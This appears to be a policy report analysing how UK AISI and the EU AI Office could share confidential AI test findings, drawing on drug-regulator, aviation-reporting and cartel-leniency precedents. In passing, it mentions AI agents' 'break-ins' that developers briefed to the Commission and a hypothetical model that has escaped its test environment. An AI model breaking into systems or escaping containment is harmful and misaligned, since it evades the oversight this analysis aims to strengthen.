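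### From the United States to the EU

If the US center made the discovery, its staff would be bound by the Trade Secrets Act, under which a federal official who discloses a company's confidential business information without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. It is debatable whether the Act covers results from the government's own tests, and few officials would want to risk prosecution while that is unsettled.

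NIST announced its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic without publishing their text. It has used another kind of contract, the cooperative research and development agreement, for its AI industry consortium. Federal law forbids an agency from disclosing confidential information it obtains from a company under such a contract. The law also lets the agency protect results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have been confidential coming from the company. A developer with such a contract could expect the center to ask for written permission before telling the AI Office anything about its model.

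### Classified findings and public requests

Either government could classify the finding if its release would damage national security, though it would be an abuse to do so merely to spare a company embarrassment. The EU might still receive a classified finding, because it has treaties on exchanging classified information with the United States (signed in 2007) and Britain (signed in 2020). Under these treaties, the recipient generally needs the sender's consent before passing the material on or using it for another purpose. A classified warning might therefore be better protected than an ordinary one, although only officials with security clearance could read the more sensitive material.

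Britain would also need American consent if part of the finding had come from an American agency in confidence. Washington may have set further conditions when it restored Britain's access to new models, but neither government has published any. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, presents Britain as one of the "honest brokers" between countries policing AI. Britain would find that role difficult if it had promised one side not to share its findings with the other.

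Freedom-of-information laws do not stop one government from sharing information with another in confidence, but they give the public a right to ask for the documents. Anyone living in the EU can ask the Commission for documents it holds, including those from foreign governments. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests, investigations or international relations, and it normally consults the sender unless the answer is obvious. The Commission and the EU courts make the final decision, so UK AISI could not guarantee the developer that its warning to the Commission would stay secret.

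### Whether the AI Office could open a case

The AI Office could probably treat the British warning as a lead and start asking questions. The European Commission's procedural rules of July 2026 do not limit the sources that may prompt a case, and they let the Commission use its investigative powers before it formally opens one. The warning alone would do little to prove a breach, because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not forbid models that can be jailbroken.

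Things would be different if the Commission put UK AISI's report in its case file. The Commission may disclose and use even confidential material from other authorities when needed to prove an infringement. Anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for proceedings also agrees that the Commission may grant access to them. If that rule covers foreign government bodies, UK AISI would be agreeing that the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts might read its report. The Commission can withhold or redact a document in exceptional circumstances, but the sender doesn't make that decision, so UK AISI might well prefer to give the warning by telephone.

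Britain could ask the AI Office to promise not to use the warning against the developer, but the wording would matter. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the Commission had collected information under EU competition law, which limited its use to the purpose for which the Commission had requested it. The Court of Justice ruled that national authorities could not use the information as evidence in their own cases, but could take it into account when deciding whether to open one. If the court took the same view here, a promise not to use the warning as evidence would still let the AI Office investigate. The developer would want the promise to rule out an investigation based on the warning too, and the Commission would have trouble agreeing to that if the warning concerned a serious danger to Europeans.

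### What Article 78 protects

When the AI Office makes the discovery, EU law governs what it may tell UK AISI. The EU AI Act's *Article 78 Confidentiality* binds the Commission, which includes the AI Office. It also binds national market surveillance authorities, as well as the bodies that check high-risk systems before sale and anyone else involved in applying the Act. Independent experts who test models for the Commission must also commit to confidentiality. According to the EU AI Act's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, Article 78 has applied since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models, so it covered what the AI Office learned from companies during that year.

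These bodies must keep information they obtain in their work confidential. The duty protects companies' trade secrets, source code and intellectual property, as well as public security, legal proceedings and the effectiveness of investigations. A developer's consent may therefore not be enough to let the AI Office share a finding. For example, the Office might withhold a finding from everyone while it is still investigating.

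Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the original purpose. An Oxford Law Blogs (2025) commentary argues that the Act leaves "strictly necessary" undefined and lets companies obstruct access merely by asserting confidentiality. The Commission's 2026 rules partly address this criticism. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, the Commission can require a company to justify each confidentiality claim, and can treat the information as not confidential if the company fails to do so.

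Some versions of the warning would fall outside Article 78. The AI Office could say that a certain kind of safeguard often fails, as long as nobody could work out which developer it had tested. British researchers could use that to choose what to test next, but they wouldn't learn from it that a model already running in British hospitals had the fault.

To name the model, the AI Office would need another legal route. One possibility is a paragraph in Article 78 that preserves the Commission's existing rights and obligations to exchange information and spread warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". Read generously, this covers an urgent warning to Britain. But it creates no new rights, and "cross-border" may refer only to borders between member states. The article's last paragraph, which is about foreign governments, is the clearer route.

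### Who counts as a regulatory authority

Under that paragraph, the Commission and the member states may, but need not, exchange confidential information "with regulatory authorities of third countries", meaning countries outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary, consistent with international and trade agreements, and covered by a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection.

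The Act does not define "regulatory authorities". On a narrow reading, the words cover only bodies with the power to regulate, so UK AISI is excluded by its own government's statement that it "is not a regulator". There are good arguments for this reading:

- EU courts usually interpret exceptions to a general rule strictly, and this paragraph is an exception to the duty of confidentiality.
- The drafters used a different term elsewhere. As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 66 Tasks of the Board* shows, the board of member states' representatives may help the EU cooperate with "competent authorities of third countries".
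- The wording closely follows the EU's medical devices regulation of 2017, where the foreign partners are mostly agencies that license or police products.

The second argument is the weakest. Article 66 is about cooperation in general and does not authorise anyone to share secrets. The drafters of such a long law may also have varied their terms without intending any difference in meaning.

On a broad reading, an authority is "regulatory" if it does public work that supports regulation, such as testing the products that regulators worry about. UK AISI tests the same models for many of the same dangers as the AI Office, and the paragraph would be less useful if it excluded the foreign bodies that know most about them. The confidentiality arrangement would still protect the company, whatever powers the recipient had.

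A more technical version of the broad reading seems stronger. UK AISI is a directorate of a government department, not a separate legal body, so the AI Office could say that it was sharing information with the department, whose ministers have regulatory powers in other fields. The US center is likewise part of the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls. The South Korean ministry that enforces the country's AI law is clearly a regulatory authority, although its institute may not be. But this argument creates a difficulty for developers, because if the department is the recipient, the information may reach ministers and officials who negotiate with the same companies over investment and contracts.

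No court appears to have ruled on the phrase, and the European Commission does not seem to have published guidance on it. *Recital 167*, which explains the purpose of the confidentiality duty, mentions only cooperation between EU and national authorities. For now, an AI Office lawyer could reasonably advise for or against sending UK AISI a developer's secrets, and a cautious one would probably advise against it.

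### Whether a confidentiality arrangement exists

Even on the broad reading, the AI Office needs a confidentiality arrangement. No published arrangement between the EU and Britain, the United States, Japan or any other non-EU member of the International Network appears to cover AI test results. The Network's general promises to cooperate would not "guarantee" confidentiality.

Britain may get the first real opportunity to agree an arrangement with the EU for sharing AI findings. The EU–UK Digital Partnership is due to begin early in 2027, according to techUK, and the two sides also planned a dialogue on cyber cooperation for December 2026. In the Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026), they reaffirmed their commitment to the Trade and Cooperation Agreement, the treaty that has governed most of their trade since Brexit. The agreement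 leaves classified information to a separate 2020 treaty and leaves the two sides to agree how to handle sensitive material that is not classified. An arrangement for AI findings could build on that last provision.

The classified-information treaties might count as confidentiality arrangements under Article 78, at least for findings that the EU classifies. They would not help with ordinary commercial secrets or settle whether UK AISI is a regulatory authority.

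In April 2024 the EU and the United States announced a dialogue between the AI Office and what was then the US AI Safety Institute, to exchange scientific information. The EU also has digital partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada that include work on AI. A company could not rely on these frameworks for cooperation to protect its secrets.

The Commission has found it easier to make arrangements with regulators. In 2024 the department that contains the AI Office signed one with Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, to support their supervision of online platforms. Both were enforcing new laws against many of the same companies. Britain has been just as ready to make agreements between its own institute and others. It signed one with Australia while Australia was still setting up its institute, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of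 understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

### How the medicines agencies share secrets

The best-developed precedent for such an arrangement is the one between the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They and the European Commission made their first confidentiality commitments in 2003. The two agencies can send each other unpublished assessments of new medicines, inspection findings and early signs that a drug on sale is harming patients.

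American rules let the FDA give confidential commercial information to foreign officials who perform "counterpart functions". The foreign agency must first state in writing that it has the legal authority to keep the information from the public, and promise not to release it unless the company gives written permission or the FDA confirms that it is no longer confidential. The FDA can share the information with the company's consent, or without it if the FDA decides that sharing would serve public health. The EMA can also send confidential material under the commitments without asking the company each time.

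The FDA took longer to start sharing trade secrets, such as the details of a manufacturing process. For years it generally needed the company's written consent to share them, so it blacked out parts of the inspection reports it sent to Europe. In 2012 Congress let the FDA share some trade secrets from inspections with foreign governments that the agency had certified as able to protect them. A new commitment in August 2017 allowed the FDA to send full inspection reports to the EU. By then the two sides had been sharing less sensitive material for 14 years.

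The commitments mainly restrict whom the recipient may tell, and leave it free to act on the information. The FDA's rules expressly allow exchanges for "cooperative law enforcement or regulatory efforts". If EU inspectors find contamination at a factory in India, the FDA can use their report to decide whether to inspect the factory itself or block its products. A similar arrangement between UK AISI and the AI Office would keep a developer's secrets from the public and competitors, but the AI Office could still use the information to fine the developer.

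Drug companies accept this partly because they already answer to both agencies. A company that sells the same drug in Europe and America has to give both agencies much the same data, and either can act against it. An exchange between the agencies may lead to action sooner, but it seldom exposes the company to a kind of authority it had hoped to avoid. A warning from UK AISI to the AI Office might expose a developer to such authority, and the AI Office cannot offer British developers or ministers an equivalent concession in return.

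The two bodies also have different duties towards the information. The AI Office must delete data once it no longer needs it for the original purpose, but a research institute may want to keep old results for years to see whether safeguards are improving across model generations. The AI Office has a statutory duty of secrecy, while UK AISI's obligations come from contracts, general English law and government rules that a foreign regulator would find harder to assess. Two medicines regulators, by contrast, start with similar files and legal duties, and want the files for similar reasons.

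A body can have a strict legal duty of secrecy without having regulatory power. The UK Statistics Authority does not regulate the businesses it surveys, but under a 2007 law its staff can go to prison for up to two years if they unlawfully disclose information that identifies one of those businesses. Parliament could impose a similar duty on UK AISI without giving it any power over developers. That would make it much easier to show the EU that UK AISI would keep information confidential, but a court could still decide that Article 78 requires the recipient to be a regulator.

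## Whether sharing with a regulator makes companies disclose less, and which safeguards would help

UK AISI may end up with fewer findings if it starts passing them to the AI Office. Critics of such sharing claim that companies will tell an institute less if they expect the information to reach a body that can fine them, even though the institute itself has no power over them. Because this effect depends on what companies expect, an institute that never shares anything could still lose information if developers believe that it does.

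A developer can disclose less in several ways. It could refuse to hand over a model, though outsiders may notice, as they did with Claude Mythos 5.1. It could hand over the model but withhold the model's raw reasoning. Or its engineers, on a lawyer's advice, might stop mentioning problems that the testers haven't asked about. UK AISI would have trouble measuring how much it lost this way, because it wouldn't know which problems the engineers had left out.

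### A worked example

Suppose a developer's engineers have found that a safeguard sometimes fails, and the company is deciding whether to tell UK AISI. The expected added penalty for telling is q × r × F, where:

- q is the chance that the information reaches the regulator
- r is the added chance of a fine if it does
- F is the size of the fine

All the inputs here are invented, except the AI Act's ceiling on fines of 3% of turnover. A company with an annual turnover of €30 billion could face a fine of up to €900 million. If q is 0.2 and r is 0.02, the expected added penalty is 0.2 × 0.02 × €900 million, or €3.6 million. A firewall that cut q to 0.02 would reduce the expected added penalty to €0.36 million.

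If UK AISI's help in repairing the safeguard were worth €2 million to the company (another invented figure), the company would disclose the finding only with the firewall in place. A regulator could get the same result by lowering the other two numbers. A promise not to use the finding as evidence would lower r, and a discount for companies that cooperate would lower F.

If a law-abiding company must already report the same fact under the AI Act, r falls towards zero, because the AI Office will learn of it anyway. If the company has illegally kept an incident from the AI Office, r could be far higher than 0.02, because telling UK AISI also creates evidence of that breach. Sharing therefore probably does little to discourage law-abiding companies from disclosing serious incidents. It is more likely to discourage them from mentioning early doubts, near-misses and results on unreleased models,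 which they may have no duty to report.

The calculation leaves out bad publicity, lawsuits and leaks to competitors. It also leaves out an order to withdraw the model, which could cost far more than €3.6 million. On the other hand, a company may value an institute's help more than the example assumes, and an actual fine would probably be well below the maximum. Companies also can't look up q or r, and with no past fines to go on, a cautious lawyer may assume the worst. A clear public promise about how the AI Office will use British findings could therefore encourage disclosure, even if the Office had never meant to use them for fines.

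### Why American pilots report to NASA

Aviation offers the best-known test of whether people disclose more when the regulator can't identify them. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington narrowly avoided a mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew descended too early at the same place and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *ASRS*, an account of the reporting system that followed, explains that the airlines had no way to share such a warning with each other.

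The FAA launched a reporting programme in the spring of 1975, but pilots didn't trust it, with some reason. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes an earlier FAA study of near-collisions, which ran from 1968 to 1971 and at first gave people who filed reports immunity from punishment. After about a year the FAA revoked the immunity, and it then received so few reports that it abandoned the study. The main pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive reports under the new programme, a former director of the reporting system recalled to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

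The FAA therefore asked NASA, a research agency with no power to punish pilots, to run the system as an "honest broker". NASA began doing so in April 1976. The FAA still pays for collecting and analysing the reports.

A NASA analyst reads each report and may call the pilot for more detail. NASA then returns the strip of the form with the pilot's name, keeps no copy and deletes anything else that could identify the people involved. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA will not ask for the reports and may not use them, or information derived from them, to punish anyone. The exceptions are reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA refers to the authorities with the names attached.

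The FAA can still act on a violation it learns of in some other way, and can record a finding even against a pilot who reported the event to NASA. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. Pilots who show a lack of competence don't get this protection.

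NASA received 1,464 reports in the first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early summary of the results. In 2023 it received 106,087, which brought the total to more than two million, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The FAA says that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

It is harder to say how much of this success came from moving the reports from the regulator to NASA. Eisenbraun writes that reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over, while AOPA's source remembered that the FAA's own programme had received none in its first six months. A tenfold rise from zero is impossible, so either the two accounts use different starting points or one of them is wrong, but both describe a large increase. Eisenbraun also traces the promise not to punish reporters to the FAA's 1975 programme. If that is right, pilots had stayed away despite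 the promise and came forward once NASA held their reports. The near-collision study suggests that the promise mattered too, though much of the testimony about it came from aviation groups that wanted to keep their immunity.

To get the extra information, the FAA had to give up some enforcement cases. In the early years, one report protected everybody involved in an incident. FAA administrator Langhorne Bond complained in 1979 that his agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977 but had been unable to take another 116 because of this immunity. He also accused an airline of giving its pilots blank forms and telling them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. His critics replied that in about 28% of the blocked cases the FAA had not asked NASA in time whether anyone had filed a report. After a fight in Congress, the FAA limited the protection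 to the person who files the report and excluded people with an earlier violation.

Pilots kept reporting after this change. The average number of reports per month rose from about 400 at the start to more than 8,800 in 2023. The increase is a poor measure of candour, though, because pilots can now file online and airlines can forward copies from their own reporting schemes. In the airline schemes, pilots report to their company under an agreement with the FAA that limits the punishment they can face, and an FAA representative normally sits on the committee that reviews the reports. Under the right conditions, pilots will report even when the regulator takes part in the review.

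Removing an AI developer's name from a report may not hide the source, because only a handful of companies make frontier models, whereas a pilot who admits to a mistake is one of many thousands. Companies also decide what to disclose with lawyers present. The failures that worry governments most may result from deliberate decisions, such as releasing a model early, and a waiver like the FAA's would not cover those. The aviation record is good evidence that fear of punishment keeps people quiet about honest mistakes, but weaker evidence about how a company would behave when protecting a product worth billions.

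### Leniency for cartels

Competition authorities get companies to disclose far worse things than a faulty safeguard by threatening them with fines. Members of a cartel secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. The EU waives or reduces the fine for a company that reveals its cartel, leaves it and cooperates with the investigation, according to its 2018 paper for the OECD. Normally, only the first company to come forward can escape the whole fine, so each member risks losing that chance if another confesses first.

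Offering leniency to companies that confess seems to work. The International Competition Network's *Guidance on Enhancing Cross-Border* (2020) reports that dozens of the competition authorities in the network have adopted leniency, and credits it with more detection and more successful prosecutions. These authorities run the programmes, so they have a reason to praise them, but American experience also suggests that leniency works. The US Justice Department used to receive about one application a year. In 1993 it made immunity automatic for the first company to confess before an investigation began, and it later reported more than one application a month.

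Under leniency, companies will sometimes tell an enforcer more than they would tell anyone else. In the worked example, r would be negative, because a company that keeps quiet is more likely to be fined than one that confesses. The AI Office could similarly promise lower fines to developers that report their own failures.

But a cartel member knows that it has broken the law and that its partners could prove it. A developer whose model has a weak safeguard may have broken no law, and it has no partners who could expose it. It might worry that a departing employee or an outside researcher will reveal the fault. It would also worry about the AI Office if the Office tested models often enough to find such faults itself. Until the Office does so, a reduced penalty for confessing would offer little to a company that expects nobody to find the fault.

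Sharing can still harm a company that seeks leniency. Under the European Commission's *Commission Notice on cooperation within the Network of Competition Authorities* (2004), a company that confesses to one authority has not applied for leniency from any other. Authorities need the company's consent to pass the confession on, unless the company has also sought leniency from the receiving authority for the same infringement, or that authority promises in writing not to use the information to punish the company or its staff. There is also an exception for evidence that one authority collects on another's behalf. The enforcers wanted to share information, so they presumably accepted these limits because they thought companies cared where a confession went next. This is the closest parallel to the worry about UK AISI and the AI Office.

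Protection from fines may not be enough to get companies to disclose problems. Applications to the Commission for leniency in cartel cases fell in the years after 2014, when a new EU law made it easier for victims of cartels to sue for damages. Many competition lawyers think the threat of lawsuits deterred companies from applying. Similarly, a developer that trusted the AI Office completely could still withhold information because it feared being sued by its customers.

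### What AI companies have done

The public record doesn't show whether sharing with a regulator makes AI companies disclose less. Anthropic and OpenAI gave UK AISI deeper access although they knew it might share findings abroad, and OpenAI showed it GPT-6 Astra after the European Commission had gained the power to fine developers. These decisions are weak evidence that sharing doesn't deter disclosure, but the companies may have thought UK AISI was unlikely to tell the Commission anything important, or their contracts may have forbidden it to do so.

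OpenAI and Anthropic also briefed the Commission on break-ins by their agents before they told the public. They may have wanted to make a good impression on a future enforcer, or they may have known that the news would come out anyway. Either way, we can't infer from these briefings whether they would disclose a fault that nobody else could discover.

If UK AISI and the AI Office published a sharing agreement, observers could better test whether sharing makes companies disclose less by comparing the access developers gave before and after the agreement. For that, UK AISI would have to publish more about this access than it does now. Even then, a fall in access might have another cause, such as a new request from the White House.

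### Limits on what the regulator may do

Purpose limitation means a body may use information only for the purpose for which it received it. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003) applies this to competition cases. Under Article 12, in the regulation's 2009 version, the Commission and national authorities may exchange confidential information, but they may use it as evidence only to apply competition law and only on the subject for which the sender collected it. Under Article 28, information the Commission gathers with its investigative powers may be used only for the purpose for which it was acquired.

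All these authorities enforce the same rules, so enforcement is the permitted use of the information they share. An agreement between UK AISI and the AI Office would have to rule out that use. The AI Office could use a British finding to design its own tests or to ask a developer to fix a problem, but not to support a fine.

Article 12 also restricts the use of shared information to punish individuals, in a way that would suit the British case well. The receiving authority may use the information for that purpose only if the sender's law has a similar penalty, or if the sender respected the rights that the individual would have had in the receiving country. British law has no penalty like the AI Act's, and a developer talking to UK AISI has no right to see a file or answer charges, because nobody has accused it of anything. It would be unfair to treat what it tells the institute as though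 it had been defending itself.

Purpose limitation would stop the AI Office from using a developer's own disclosures as evidence against it. The Office would have to give up some cases, as the FAA did when it granted immunity, because it might hold good proof of a breach but have to find the same fault again independently. That could take months, and the developer might have replaced the model by then.

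The rule could fail if it covers only evidence, because the AI Office might still open a case because of UK AISI's finding, as the Spanish banks ruling allowed national authorities to do. The 2004 notice closes part of this gap for leniency cases. When one authority tells the network about a case that began with a confession, the others may not use that notification to start their own investigations. The AI Office could promise the same for findings from UK AISI. To show that it had kept the promise, it would need a dated record of everything UK AISI sent and of the separate source that led to each investigation.

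Developers might also abuse the rule by telling UK AISI about every possible fault in the hope that regulators couldn't then use the information, much as Bond's airline told its pilots to file reports. The FAA addresses this by protecting only the report, not the facts in it. The AI Office should likewise remain free to act on a reported weakness if it finds the same weakness in its own tests or a customer complains about it.

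### Separate staff

NASA works as a firewall because it is a different agency with its own staff, premises and reputation. The AI Office could build a weaker firewall internally by having its safety unit receive British findings and blocking its compliance unit from opening the files. In the worked example, this would lower q, the chance that the information reaches the people who prepare fines.

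It would also remove one of the main benefits of a combined body. A scientist who learned from UK AISI that a developer's tests were misleading could not warn the colleague reviewing that developer's report. With about 140 staff in total, the Office might need to hire or borrow a second group of testers for its investigations. Developers would still have to trust that whoever was in charge of both units would not pass information between them.

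The experience of investment banks suggests that internal barriers can fail. Around 2000, several large American banks had rules to keep their research analysts independent of colleagues who sold companies' shares. Regulators found that those colleagues had influenced the research anyway, and in 2003 ten firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle the cases. Both groups worked for the same bosses and benefited from the same deals. Scientists and lawyers at the AI Office won't earn bonuses from fines, but they share superiors who want successful cases.

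A firewall would be more convincing if the Office logged who opened each file, kept staff who had read British findings off any case against the same company for a year or two, and let an outside auditor check compliance. A rule excluding leaked findings from evidence would help most, because it would remove much of the reason to leak them.

### The company's permission

UK AISI could instead ask the developer before each transfer. Competition authorities already work this way with leniency applicants. One European authority told the International Competition Network (2018) that in leniency cases it exchanges information with foreign agencies before surprise inspections only if the applicant has given a waiver. Britain has a similar arrangement in cybersecurity. In 2023 the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps companies under attack, signed an agreement with the Information Commissioner's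 Office, which can fine companies for losing personal data. The agreement confirms that the centre won't pass on what a company tells it in confidence without first seeking the company's consent.

Requiring the developer's consent gives it the strongest protection, since it can see what UK AISI wants to send and to whom. But it also lets the developer block the findings the AI Office most needs. A company would let UK AISI report that a safeguard had improved but might refuse when it had got worse, so the Office would receive a selection of findings that favoured the company.

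Developers could also feel pressure to consent, because the AI Office might treat a refusal as a reason to investigate if it learned of one. UK AISI would therefore have to keep refusals secret. Under the 2004 notice, a company cannot withdraw its consent to a transfer, so the receiving authority can rely on what it gets. For AI findings, a deadline for replying would also be useful, so that a developer could not stop a transfer by failing to respond.

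### Findings without names

UK AISI could tell the AI Office about a pattern without saying whose model showed it. NASA routinely does this with aviation safety reports. Eisenbraun describes a case in which an air traffic controller near Las Vegas directed a pilot to fly at 3,500 feet where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800. NASA, which already had another report of the same problem, alerted the FAA. The FAA changed its procedures without needing to know who the pilots were.

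That worked because the FAA could repair the fault itself. The AI Office can't repair a model, and it can't ask the developer to do so without knowing who the developer is. It could send every developer the same question, for instance whether its safeguards hold in very long conversations, but this takes longer and lets the company with the flaw know what to hide.

With so few frontier developers, the Office may also guess which company is involved. A description such as "a leading closed model released this summer" would leave perhaps three or four candidates, and anyone who reads the trade press could probably narrow it down further. Statistical agencies often refuse to publish figures based on fewer than three businesses. UK AISI could use a similar rule and wait until it had seen a fault in several companies' models, but then the Office would never learn of a dangerous fault found in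 only one company's models.

Even a pattern that hides which companies it came from can mislead a regulator. NASA warns that the voluntary reports it collects are not a representative sample of what happens in the air. If most of the weaknesses UK AISI knew of came from the two most candid developers, the AI Office might mistake those for the industry's main problem and miss a worse one at a company that discloses nothing.

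### When the danger is imminent

No safeguard should stop UK AISI from warning about a model that is about to help somebody kill people. In the American aviation reporting system, if a pilot reports an urgent hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and quickly warns the FAA, but it sends on reports of accidents or crimes with the names included. Most AI warnings could also leave out identifying details. But if UK AISI found that a model already on sale gave reliable instructions for making a pathogen, a warning would be nearly useless unless it named the model.

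An exception for such cases protects the public and gives the AI Office information it would otherwise lack. Most of the drawbacks fall on the institute, because developers will be most reluctant to talk about the faults the exception covers. If the exception is vague, they will expect that any serious finding could qualify. UK AISI could limit the damage by publishing the conditions in advance. These might be that there is a credible risk of deaths or major disruption within days or weeks, that people can already use the model or it has escaped its test environment, and that the developer has failed to contain the danger or cannot do so in time. A named senior official should decide whether to share the information and tell the developer at once, unless doing so would increase the danger.

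The AI Office could then use the warning to stop the harm but not to impose a fine. The drafters would have to ban its use as evidence only for fines, because a complete ban would also block interim measures, which require a preliminary finding of a breach. Developers would still have a strong reason to stay quiet, because losing the European market for three months could cost more than a fine. The exception could also fail if officials are too cautious to use it. If UK AISI's staff believed they would lose access to the next model by invoking it, they might persuade themselves that a danger was not yet imminent. A duty to consult an official outside the institute within a day of finding a danger would make that harder.
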